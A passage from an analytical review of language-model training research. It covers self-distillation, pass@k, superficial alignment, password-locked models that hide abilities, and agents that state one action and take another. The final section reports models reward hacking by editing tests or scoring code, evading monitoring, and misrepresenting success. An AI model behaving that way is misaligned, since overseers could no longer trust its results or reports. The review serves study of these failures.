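The researchers next fine-tuned the model on its own answers, each time using 800 correct ones. When the model had written them unaided, its score on AIME 2024 fell slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent. When it had written them with the full solution in view, its score fell to 20.2 per cent, and its score on MATH500, an easier set, fell from 92.2 to 65.5 per cent.

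SDPO had the same problem on DAPO. With full solutions in view, SDPO lowered the model's AIME 2024 score by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can't tell which problems need method A and which need method B, so it gives each method a probability of 0.3 and gives "Wait" 0.4. Each method is right for half of the problems. With the solution in view, the self-teacher gives 0.9 to the right method and 0.05 to each of the other two options. SDPO's loss is then lowest when the model gives about 0.45 to each method and 0.1 to "Wait". The model learns to say "Wait" less often because the self-teacher always gives it a low probability, but it doesn't learn which method to use, because that information was only in the solution.

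Kim and colleagues also tested the explanation by penalising the ten words during GRPO. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, fine-tuned two other models on their own correct answers, written without expressions of doubt. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, one model fell from four right answers to two (13.3 to 6.7 per cent) and the other from five to one (16.7 to 3.3 per cent).

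These experiments make it likely that removing doubt causes some of the damage, but they don't fully separate its effect from that of shortening the answers. Answers written with the solution in view were about a sixth as long as unaided ones, so a model that copies them does much less computation and also loses its habit of checking. Penalising "wait" or "check" shortened the answers too.

Shorter answers had looked like an advantage in SDPO's original experiments. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues think the results differ because some problem sets are more varied than others. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and LiveCodeBench v6 repeats the same 131 problems, so a model can learn a routine and apply it confidently. When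 they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly scored well on those problems. With 512 it fell behind GRPO, and on new competition problems it did worse than the original Qwen3-8B.

The simplest remedy is to show the self-teacher less of the solution. When Kim and colleagues removed the working and left only the final write-up, SDPO did much less harm, although the model still finished below its starting score on new problems. Freezing the self-teacher also helped. A self-teacher that is updated along with the model picks up the model's new confidence and reinforces it, so the answers get shorter each round.

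Showing the self-teacher a critique of the model's own attempt instead of a solution might work better, because a critique can make the self-teacher more likely to hesitate. In the logic-puzzle experiment described at the start, including a critique made words such as "Wait" more likely just after an error. Kim and colleagues tested only solutions as context, so it remains unknown whether training with critiques would preserve a model's habit of checking its work.

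## Tests that separate an unused ability from a missing one

When a model fails, reads a critique and then succeeds, the critique may have supplied exactly the information the model lacked, since most critiques contain some information about the task. If the critique contained none, the success would show that the first failure was stylistic and that the model could have written the better answer all along, because its weights did not change between the two answers.

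*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it does a task well across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not.

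"Try again" is like the first prompt, and a critique that states the key lemma of a proof is like the dictionary. Many critiques fall between the two. The definition also requires success across a set of inputs, but a revision is usually one answer to one question. It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

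### Asking the same question many times

The simplest way round the problem is to leave out the critique and sample many answers to the original question. If a right answer turns up, nothing in the prompt can have supplied it. Researchers report the result as pass@k. They usually draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

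$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one right answer in ten, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, teaches models to solve new problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in their tests of Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and the easier MATH500.

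| Training | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score on Omni-MATH, but with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems than the untrained one. On AIME 2024, an untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained copy solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the untrained model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the untrained model had missed.

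*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves one problem 40 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to 0.1 per cent. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 21 to 45 per cent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 61.

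Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities stay within the limits of their base models, which is a little too strong even for their own data. With Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms they compared, the trained model was about half a point ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. Such a small lead isn't evidence of new abilities, but it doesn't fit the claim that the base model always overtakes the trained one.

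By contrast, a model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. One would expect this when training supplies something the model lacked.

### Lucky guesses

One correct answer among hundreds of samples may be due to chance. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of samples behind the study's pass@k curves for AIME, would include the right answer 64 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, like some of those in *Feedback Friction*, ten random guesses include the right answer 94 per cent of the time. Chance is less of a problem with code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

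Yue and colleagues read the working behind right answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. In school maths, the untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. For AIME, they first removed 12 problems that looked guessable because the model occasionally got them right without any working. Among the hardest of the remaining problems, the untrained model had sound working for five of six (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for four of six.

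Checking by hand isn't foolproof either. One of the two AIME solutions printed as examples of correct reasoning by the untrained model is for a problem about what 900 residents own. The final method is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so its answer, 73, is correct. The model was evidently able to find the right method, but it would have got the answer wrong if it had made only one of the mistakes.

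Some replies to Yue and colleagues start from this weakness. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), Wen and colleagues check whether the reasoning is valid as well as the final answer, and argue that reinforcement learning does improve the reasoning. The 2026 paper also cites work claiming that longer training on more varied tasks extends the range of problems a model can solve.

### Problems the untrained model never solved

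*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) addresses this more directly. It selected problems that the model failed in all 256 attempts before training, then retested the model on them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, including problems from a benchmark not used in training. But the model also stopped solving other problems, and these losses offset more of the gain as training continued.

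Chance probably accounts for part of both changes. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. If it does, a second batch of 256 attempts from the same untrained model has about a 40 per cent chance of including a success, which would make the problem look newly solvable. The best control is therefore to sample the untrained model again and count how many problems switch between solved and unsolved without any training.

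By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues, arguing that training a model only on its own samples mostly shifts probability among answers it could already give. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that the outcome depends on how close the model is to solving the task. Training makes existing successes more frequent, but it may also produce new behaviour at the edge of what the model can do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) claims to prove a condition that covers both findings. Roughly, the untrained model overtakes the trained one if and only if training lowers the success rate on a group of problems that the untrained model rarely solved.

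This debate matters less for ordinary failures. If a right answer with sound working turns up within ten or twenty samples, the model almost certainly had the ability and didn't use it the first time. If none turns up in 256, the success rate is probably below about 1 per cent, but that doesn't show that the ability is missing. With SDPO, a model eventually solved some problems on which fewer than one attempt in 2,000 had succeeded, although it also had error messages to learn from.

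### Changing the model as little as possible

Another test is to change the model or its prompt very slightly. A large improvement from a tiny change suggests that most of the ability was already there.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known example, LIMA, by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 new prompts, human judges found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases and at least as good as Google's Bard's in 58 per cent. LIMA could hold a conversation of several turns even though the fine-tuning set contained none, and adding 30 such conversations made it much better at this.

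Zhou and colleagues explain this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, the first stage, when it learns to predict text. Later tuning, which they call alignment, teaches it which style and format to use with people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a model before and after tuning, token by token. They had the tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned model, Llama-2-7b, the same preceding text and recorded how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. The untuned model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and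 "sorry", while words that carried factual content were usually the untuned model's first choice too. In a separate test, some untuned models matched or beat tuned ones when the prompt included three worked examples and a general instruction.

These percentages understate how much tuning matters. The untuned model predicts each token after reading the tuned model's text up to that point, so it never has to start an answer itself, and a good opening makes the rest easier to predict. A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is right. In the range example, the correction depends on a single token, and in Tsui's tests the word "Wait" was enough to make Qwen3-14B correct most of the planted errors.

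*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds that these early studies show superficial methods can achieve some of what tuning does, but don't establish how much of tuning is superficial. Other critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more training, which is odd if tuning only sets the style.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame part of this dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge". They propose measuring how much information one has to add to a model before it does a task well:

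$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P$ a program that can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the minimum, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on it.

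Researchers tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, translation and following instructions. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pre-trained could also perform strongly, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers trained the models further, programs several orders of magnitude shorter were enough. This suggests that the ability comes mostly from pre-training, but later training makes it far easier to use, which is a bigger change than learning a polite tone.

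A critique's short length, often under a hundred bytes, is weak evidence that the model already had the ability. The program has to work for the whole task, while a critique only has to work for one question and may be long enough to contain the answer. A fairer test is to write one fixed instruction before seeing the questions and count how many first-attempt failures it prevents. The experiment that added the word "ALL" to a writing prompt was such a test, and its large effect suggests that most of the missing concepts were stylistic errors.

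### Hiding an ability on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues created cases where they knew the ability was there, which nobody knows for certain in the tests so far. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. They did the same for competition maths, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

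For tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others. Training could also unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. A handful of solutions cannot teach a model to program, so fast recovery that carries over to other problems is strong evidence of an unused ability.

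Training on poor examples worked less well. When the solutions came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below what it could do with the password. So a poor result after training on mediocre revisions doesn't show that the ability is missing.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the ability in code and critiques. It did worse in maths, because the model, while imitating Pythia-1B, gave almost no right answers to reward. Repeated sampling can therefore mislead, because a model can have an ability that appears in almost none of its samples.

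These locks are probably easier to undo than natural failures. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into the models, which may have made it easy to recover, and even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. In a toy experiment, very small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Ordinary models also recover less of their unused ability. In the CodeGen-Mono experiment, training on 78 revisions left the single-attempt score far below what the model could already reach in ten attempts.

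### Copying the style without the ability

Training can also make a model's answers look better when the ability is missing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's conversations and answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

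The imitation model resembled ChatGPT mostly in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13 per cent of the time, and the imitation model 81 per cent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. In one example, the imitation model's comparison of two machine learning methods had the same layout as ChatGPT's mostly correct answer but was entirely wrong.

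On trivia questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20 per cent before this training and 15 per cent afterwards, compared with 31 per cent for ChatGPT. Some of the drop may be stylistic, since the test requires an exact match and chatty answers are less likely to match. When the researchers instead trained the model on 6,000 short trivia questions and answers written by ChatGPT, it scored 27 per cent. They present this as successful imitation of one specific skill, but 6,000 facts cover few of those in the test, so I suspect the training mainly taught the model to put facts it had already learned into the expected form.

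Training a model on its revised answers may make people prefer its answers without reducing its mistakes. Evaluators can't distinguish this from real improvement using human preference alone, so they also need a measure of correctness that style doesn't affect.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first sorted facts by how well PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could recall them. They asked the model about each fact 170 times, using ten prompts with different worked examples, and called the fact unknown if no answer was right. By this test, 36 per cent of the facts were unknown. Even after fine-tuning, the model got at most 3.2 per cent of unknown test facts right, so the sorting seems to have worked.

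They then trained each copy of the model on a different kind of fact and tested it on other facts. The table gives percentage accuracy at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data. "Well-known facts" are those the original model always got right when it chose its most probable answer.

| Facts used for training | All test facts, best point | All test facts, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
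|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others, and its other knowledge deteriorated most once it had learned them. After 50 passes, it got nearly half of the well-known facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues think it had learned to give answers that had no basis in its existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned names become more probable even where they are irrelevant.

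Stopping training early prevented most of the damage, and so did replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". A model trained with the "I don't know" answers, on an equal mix of known and unknown facts, answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. It answered 22 per cent of all the test questions wrongly, compared with 57 per cent for a model trained on the real answers, but it also answered fewer correctly, 36 per cent compared with 43 per cent.

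The table is also evidence against a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training on facts that the model sometimes recalled worked better than training on facts it always recalled, even though the format was the same. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches a model both a style and how to use its knowledge better. They tested only one model and short answers, so the size of these effects may differ for other models or longer answers.

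### Three errors put to the test

A critique could lead to a perfect revision of a summary that omits the main point, a program with an off-by-one bug, or an answer about a date the model doesn't know.

| First failure | Result that points to a stylistic error | Result that points to a capability error |
|---|---|---|
| Summary omits the main point | Many summaries sampled without a critique include it, or one fixed instruction brings it in | When asked directly for the main point, the model names something else, however the question is worded |
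| Off-by-one bug | Several sampled programs pass all the tests | No program passes, and the model also miscounts the steps of a simple loop |
| Unknown date | With some wordings, the right date is the most common answer | In hundreds of samples, the right date is no more common than the dates around it |

When a capable model's summary leaves out the main point, the failure is usually stylistic, because the point is in the text and the model only has to select it. Even FeedME sometimes fixed a critique's main complaint without seeing the critique. If the failure is stylistic, training on a few hundred revisions should lead the model to include the main point when it summarises new texts. If the model can't tell what matters in a text, the same training will probably produce longer and more confident summaries that still miss the point. To tell these cases apart, judges should check new summaries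 against a list of what each text says. The summaries should be of similar length, because judges may prefer longer ones.

In the bug example, if some samples already pass, training on the corrected program should mainly make a correct first attempt more likely. The model is more likely to lack the ability in an unfamiliar programming language whose ranges work differently. In that case, training should help with programs that use the same kind of range, and the success rate over many attempts should also rise. If the request is ambiguous, as "from 1 to n" was, sampling will produce both versions, which shows that the model only didn't know which one the user wanted.

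For the date, one right answer among many samples is little evidence that the model knows it. If there are 50 plausible years, 170 random guesses will include the right one about 97 per cent of the time. The test is whether the right year comes up more often than the others. If it does, training on the revision should make the model's recall more reliable, and Gekhman and colleagues found that facts of this kind were the most useful training examples. If it doesn't, the critique supplied the date. Enough repetition may teach the model that one date, but it won't help with others, and training on many such revisions could teach the model to guess. It would be better to train it to say that it doesn't know, or to look the date up.

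## Studies of models that state the right action and take another

A language model that acts step by step in a game or computer system is usually called an agent. Agents sometimes work out the right action in their own text and then take a different one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. It differs from the generation-verification gap, which measures what a model gains by judging its finished answers. The agent gets no feedback from a critic between reasoning and acting, so new information can't explain the mismatch.

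There are at least three possible explanations for why a model states the right action and takes another. It may derive the right action and still write a different one. It may choose an action without using a relevant fact that it would state correctly if asked. Or its training may have rewarded something else, and that incentive overrides what the model can say about the right action.

### Calculating one button and pressing another

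Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between stating the right action and taking it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which the model repeatedly chooses which of several buttons to press. Each press gives a random reward around an average that is fixed for that button but unknown to the model. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, so it must divide them between trying new buttons and pressing the best one it has found.

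The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, handles this by adding a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely pressed. In the simple version that appears in the researchers' examples, a button pressed $n$ times has the score

$$\text{score} = \text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{1/n}.$$

An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it returns to any of them. One of the examples looks like this after three presses:

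| Button | Presses | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | −0.91 |
| Yellow | 0 | – | infinite |
| Orange | 0 | – | infinite |

The rule selects yellow or orange next, whereas a greedy player would press green, which looks best so far. Green's first reward was lucky. Later in the example, green's average falls to 0.54 after four presses, red's rises to 1.13 after three, and the rule switches to red.

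Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B, an open Google model, write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 games of 50 steps each. To measure "knowing", they checked whether the button the model scored highest really had the highest score, without requiring exact arithmetic. To measure "doing", they called a press optimal if that button had the highest score of all, greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried, and "other" otherwise.

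The model correctly calculated which button was optimal in 87 per cent of steps. In those steps, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time and the greedy one 58 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives 89 per cent for correct calculations and 64 per cent for greedy presses.

Under these definitions, a press can count as greedy only while some button is still untried. Once the model has tried them all, the best tried button is the best button overall, and pressing it counts as optimal. So in the typical failure, the model correctly worked out that an untried button ranked first, then pressed one it had already tried. The failures also aren't independent, because a model that never presses yellow adds another greedy press at nearly every remaining step. The 58 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would contradict itself on a fresh problem. Still, the model redid the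 calculation at every step and kept acting against the result.

This looks like a failure to carry out the rule, but the model also had to maximise its total reward, and pressing a button that has given high rewards is a natural way to try. If training had made the model favour whatever has worked so far, its greedy presses would be closer to that incentive overriding the rule than to a slip.

### What reinforcement learning changed

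Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own reasoning and presses, using the payoffs as rewards. Training reduced both models' regret, the reward lost compared with always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only about 40 per cent of them before training and about 12 percentage points more afterwards. It also copied its own history less often. When one action appeared up to ten times in that history, the share of presses that went to the most frequent action fell from 70 to 35 per cent.

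According to the abstract, this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect and does not show by how much. The researchers measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train. Their results for the trained models cover rewards, exploration and copying, but not whether each button press matched the calculation before it. A model could explore more because it now acts on its calculations, or because it has learned a habit of trying new buttons.

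Some of the other results suggest that habit matters a great deal:

- When the agent had to try every button once at the start, the largest model came close to UCB's performance without any training.
- An extra reward during training for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50 to 70 per cent.
- Fine-tuning on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule brought a model's regret to about the rule's own level, whether or not the training text included the calculations.

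The last result shows that a model can learn to take the right actions without writing down a reason. Its written reasoning may therefore not reflect what determines its actions, and correcting the reasoning may not correct the action.

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in small models that search scientific papers to answer questions. A model may write that the answer is probably in another section and then repeat the search it has just made. Wang and colleagues trained models to draft a plan before searching, and rewarded both the plan and the final answer. The trained models took fewer steps without losing accuracy. The main results measure accuracy and efficiency, so they don't show how often the models followed their plans.

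### Beliefs and preferences in a grid world

A model can make a bad move because it misjudges the situation, prefers the wrong outcome, or fails to act on what it believes and prefers. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, move through a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid at every step. The main data are 3,194 moves from 200 runs.

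The researchers recovered the model's beliefs by asking it direct questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall, and by training probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a particular fact from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. These probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.

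Okcu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's preferences from its choices. Their version gives each state of the game a value $g$ and assumes that the agent tends to move to states with higher values. They then chose the values that best fitted the model's actual moves.

The belief-action gap combines the two estimates. If $q$ is the estimated belief about the current state $s$, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the gap for the chosen action is

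$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives an 80 per cent chance that the agent is in a cell where moving up is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0, and a 20 per cent chance that it is in one where these values are reversed. Moving up is then worth 0.8 on average and moving right 0.2, so an agent that moves right has a belief-action gap of 0.6. If the agent knew its cell for certain, it could earn 1 instead of 0.8. The researchers count this 0.2 separately, as the value of perfect information about the state.

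The researchers compared moves the model made immediately with moves it made after reasoning. In the table, the first three rows are for states held out from fitting, and the last two are averages over all moves.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe names the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is right to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Preference model predicts the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |
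| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the language model's moves closer to its beliefs and preferences without giving it a clearer idea of where it is. The preference model is too weak to support much of that conclusion. Before reasoning, it predicted 29.2 per cent of moves, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing randomly among the four possible moves. The gap measures how far a move departs from values fitted to the language model's own moves, so a poor fit can produce a large gap by itself. The fit was better after reasoning, which may explain much of the fall in the gap. The values from before and after reasoning may also be on different scales, because the researchers fitted them separately.

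The probes have a similar limitation. Once the model has reasoned, they read the last few tokens before its move, when it may no longer need to represent its exact position. Lower probe accuracy there doesn't mean that the model has become more uncertain about its position.

The direct questions give better evidence. The researchers repeatedly forced the model to name a move during its reasoning and, for a sample of decisions, also asked it six questions about the walls, the key and the door. The model's preferred move changed 682 times in this sample, but in only 14 of those cases did any of the six answers switch between right and wrong. In 161 cases the preferred move went from a best move to a worse one. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of these, so a new mistake about the surroundings can't explain them. In the other 95, at least one answer was wrong before or after the change, so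 false beliefs may still explain some of the bad moves.

In three other cases the model walked into a wall, although it answered correctly when asked whether that direction was blocked. The model may have known about the wall but not used that knowledge when it moved, or the question may have prompted it to work out something it had not considered. The researchers chose these cases because they were failures, so the cases show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

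So neither false beliefs nor bad preferences explain all the bad moves. The main evidence for a separate fault between belief and action is that the model sometimes gave correct answers and still moved badly. The belief-action gap itself provides much less evidence.

### A probe that detects hazards the answers miss

The largest claim of this sort comes from a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They gave 400 patient messages and notes to Qwen2.5-7B. Doctors had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe trained on the model's internal activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, but the model's written answers detected only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and report a 53-point gap between the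 model's knowledge and its actions.

Subtracting one figure from the other makes no sense, because they measure different things. AUROC is the chance that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random benign one. The 45.1 per cent is sensitivity, the share of hazards detected at one cut-off. A system could score every hazard above every benign case, giving an AUROC of 100 per cent, and still detect only 45 per cent of hazards because its cut-off was too high.

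Comparing the probe with the model's answers on accuracy is fairer, and the difference is still large. The probe classified 96 per cent of the 400 cases correctly, while the model's answers were correct in 70 per cent. The probe made 15 mistakes, so it detected about 90 per cent of the hazards even if every mistake was a missed hazard.

Some of that difference came from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed others with much the same meaning, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose from 45.1 to 72.9 per cent, which means the model had detected about half of the hazards first counted as missed.

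The probe's success is also only weak evidence that the model distinguishes hazards from benign cases. The researchers trained the probe on the doctors' verdicts, so it could have learned that distinction even if the model doesn't use it. The probe already reached 96.4 per cent AUROC at the first of the model's 28 layers, so much of the information was probably in the wording of the messages.

The wording of the cases may also have shown who wrote them. A doctor invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages. A rule that called every invented case hazardous and every real one benign would be right 80 per cent of the time, more often than the model, without any medical knowledge. Testing the probe only on the invented cases would show how much it depends on the difference between invented and real ones.

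Basu and colleagues next tried to correct the model's errors by changing its internal activity. They also tested Steerling-8B, which passes its computations through thousands of labelled medical concepts that a user can adjust. The table gives the best result for each approach and a random control for the first.

| Change | Missed hazards newly detected | Detected hazards newly missed |
|---|---|---|
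| Hazard-related concepts switched off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard-related features amplified (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activity shifted at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Activity shifted at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the labelled concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and amplifying features changed no verdicts. The last two methods helped a little when the researchers applied them strongly. These counts cover only the hazards, so they don't show whether the methods also produced false alarms.

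The last two methods are nearly the same, since both shift the model's activity from its average in missed hazards towards its average in detected ones. Because the scoring program misclassified about half of the missed hazards, the shift may have been partly towards certain phrases rather than towards detecting danger. Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring does not bias their estimates because it was the same with and without the changes, but they do not account for its use in choosing the direction of the shift.

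The corrections may have failed because the model has knowledge it can't act on, but the results fit equally well with the probe reading something the model never uses. Okcu and colleagues ran into the same problem in the grid world. They could predict how decided the model was from its internal activity, but a targeted change to that activity produced the intended move only 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as a random change.

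### Exploits that a model describes as unwanted

In the cases so far, the model gains nothing from acting against what it knows, but it can gain a higher score when the test is flawed. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models given programming and research tasks tried to get impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Some models changed the tests or the scoring code, and others found the answer that the scoring program used to check their work.

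METR had tested the tasks on people and models beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear, so the models probably did not misunderstand them. When asked, the models also disavowed such strategies and showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour. These disavowals are limited evidence, however, because a model may have learned to condemn cheating when asked about it, yet not have considered the matter while it worked.

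Text that a model writes during the task is more informative. For *BaitBench* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and collected 681 runs in which an agent exploited one. The agent named the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid in 404 of these runs (59 per cent), but in 291 of the 404 it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. The agent questioned the method and used it anyway in only the other 113 of those 404, about 17 per cent of all runs.

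*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that acknowledged the rules of a game, dismissed the legitimate options and then cheated. An agent that had cheated once almost always did so again, which the researchers take as a sign of deliberate exploitation. The repetition does make an accident unlikely, but the agent may also have been copying its earlier move, which was still in its context. The smallest model in the bandit experiment repeated frequent actions even when they gave low rewards. The reasoning before the first exploit is therefore better evidence of deliberate exploitation than the repetition is.

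Agents also state the right action and take another in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of the real coding sessions it examined, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about the same share. In some of these cases, agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly did so.

Training is a plausible cause of this mismatch. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) notes that when a model cheats successfully during training, the reward reinforces the cheating. If a program checks only whether the tests pass, the model gets the same reward for disabling a test as for writing a working solution. It can then learn to disable tests from these rewards while learning from other examples to say that doing so is wrong.

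A model can understand an exploit without using it, and here that gap between knowing and doing is welcome. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models visibly exploited the scoring only if they also showed, when questioned, that they understood how it could be exploited. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this understanding, but their safety behaviour sometimes kept them from acting on it.

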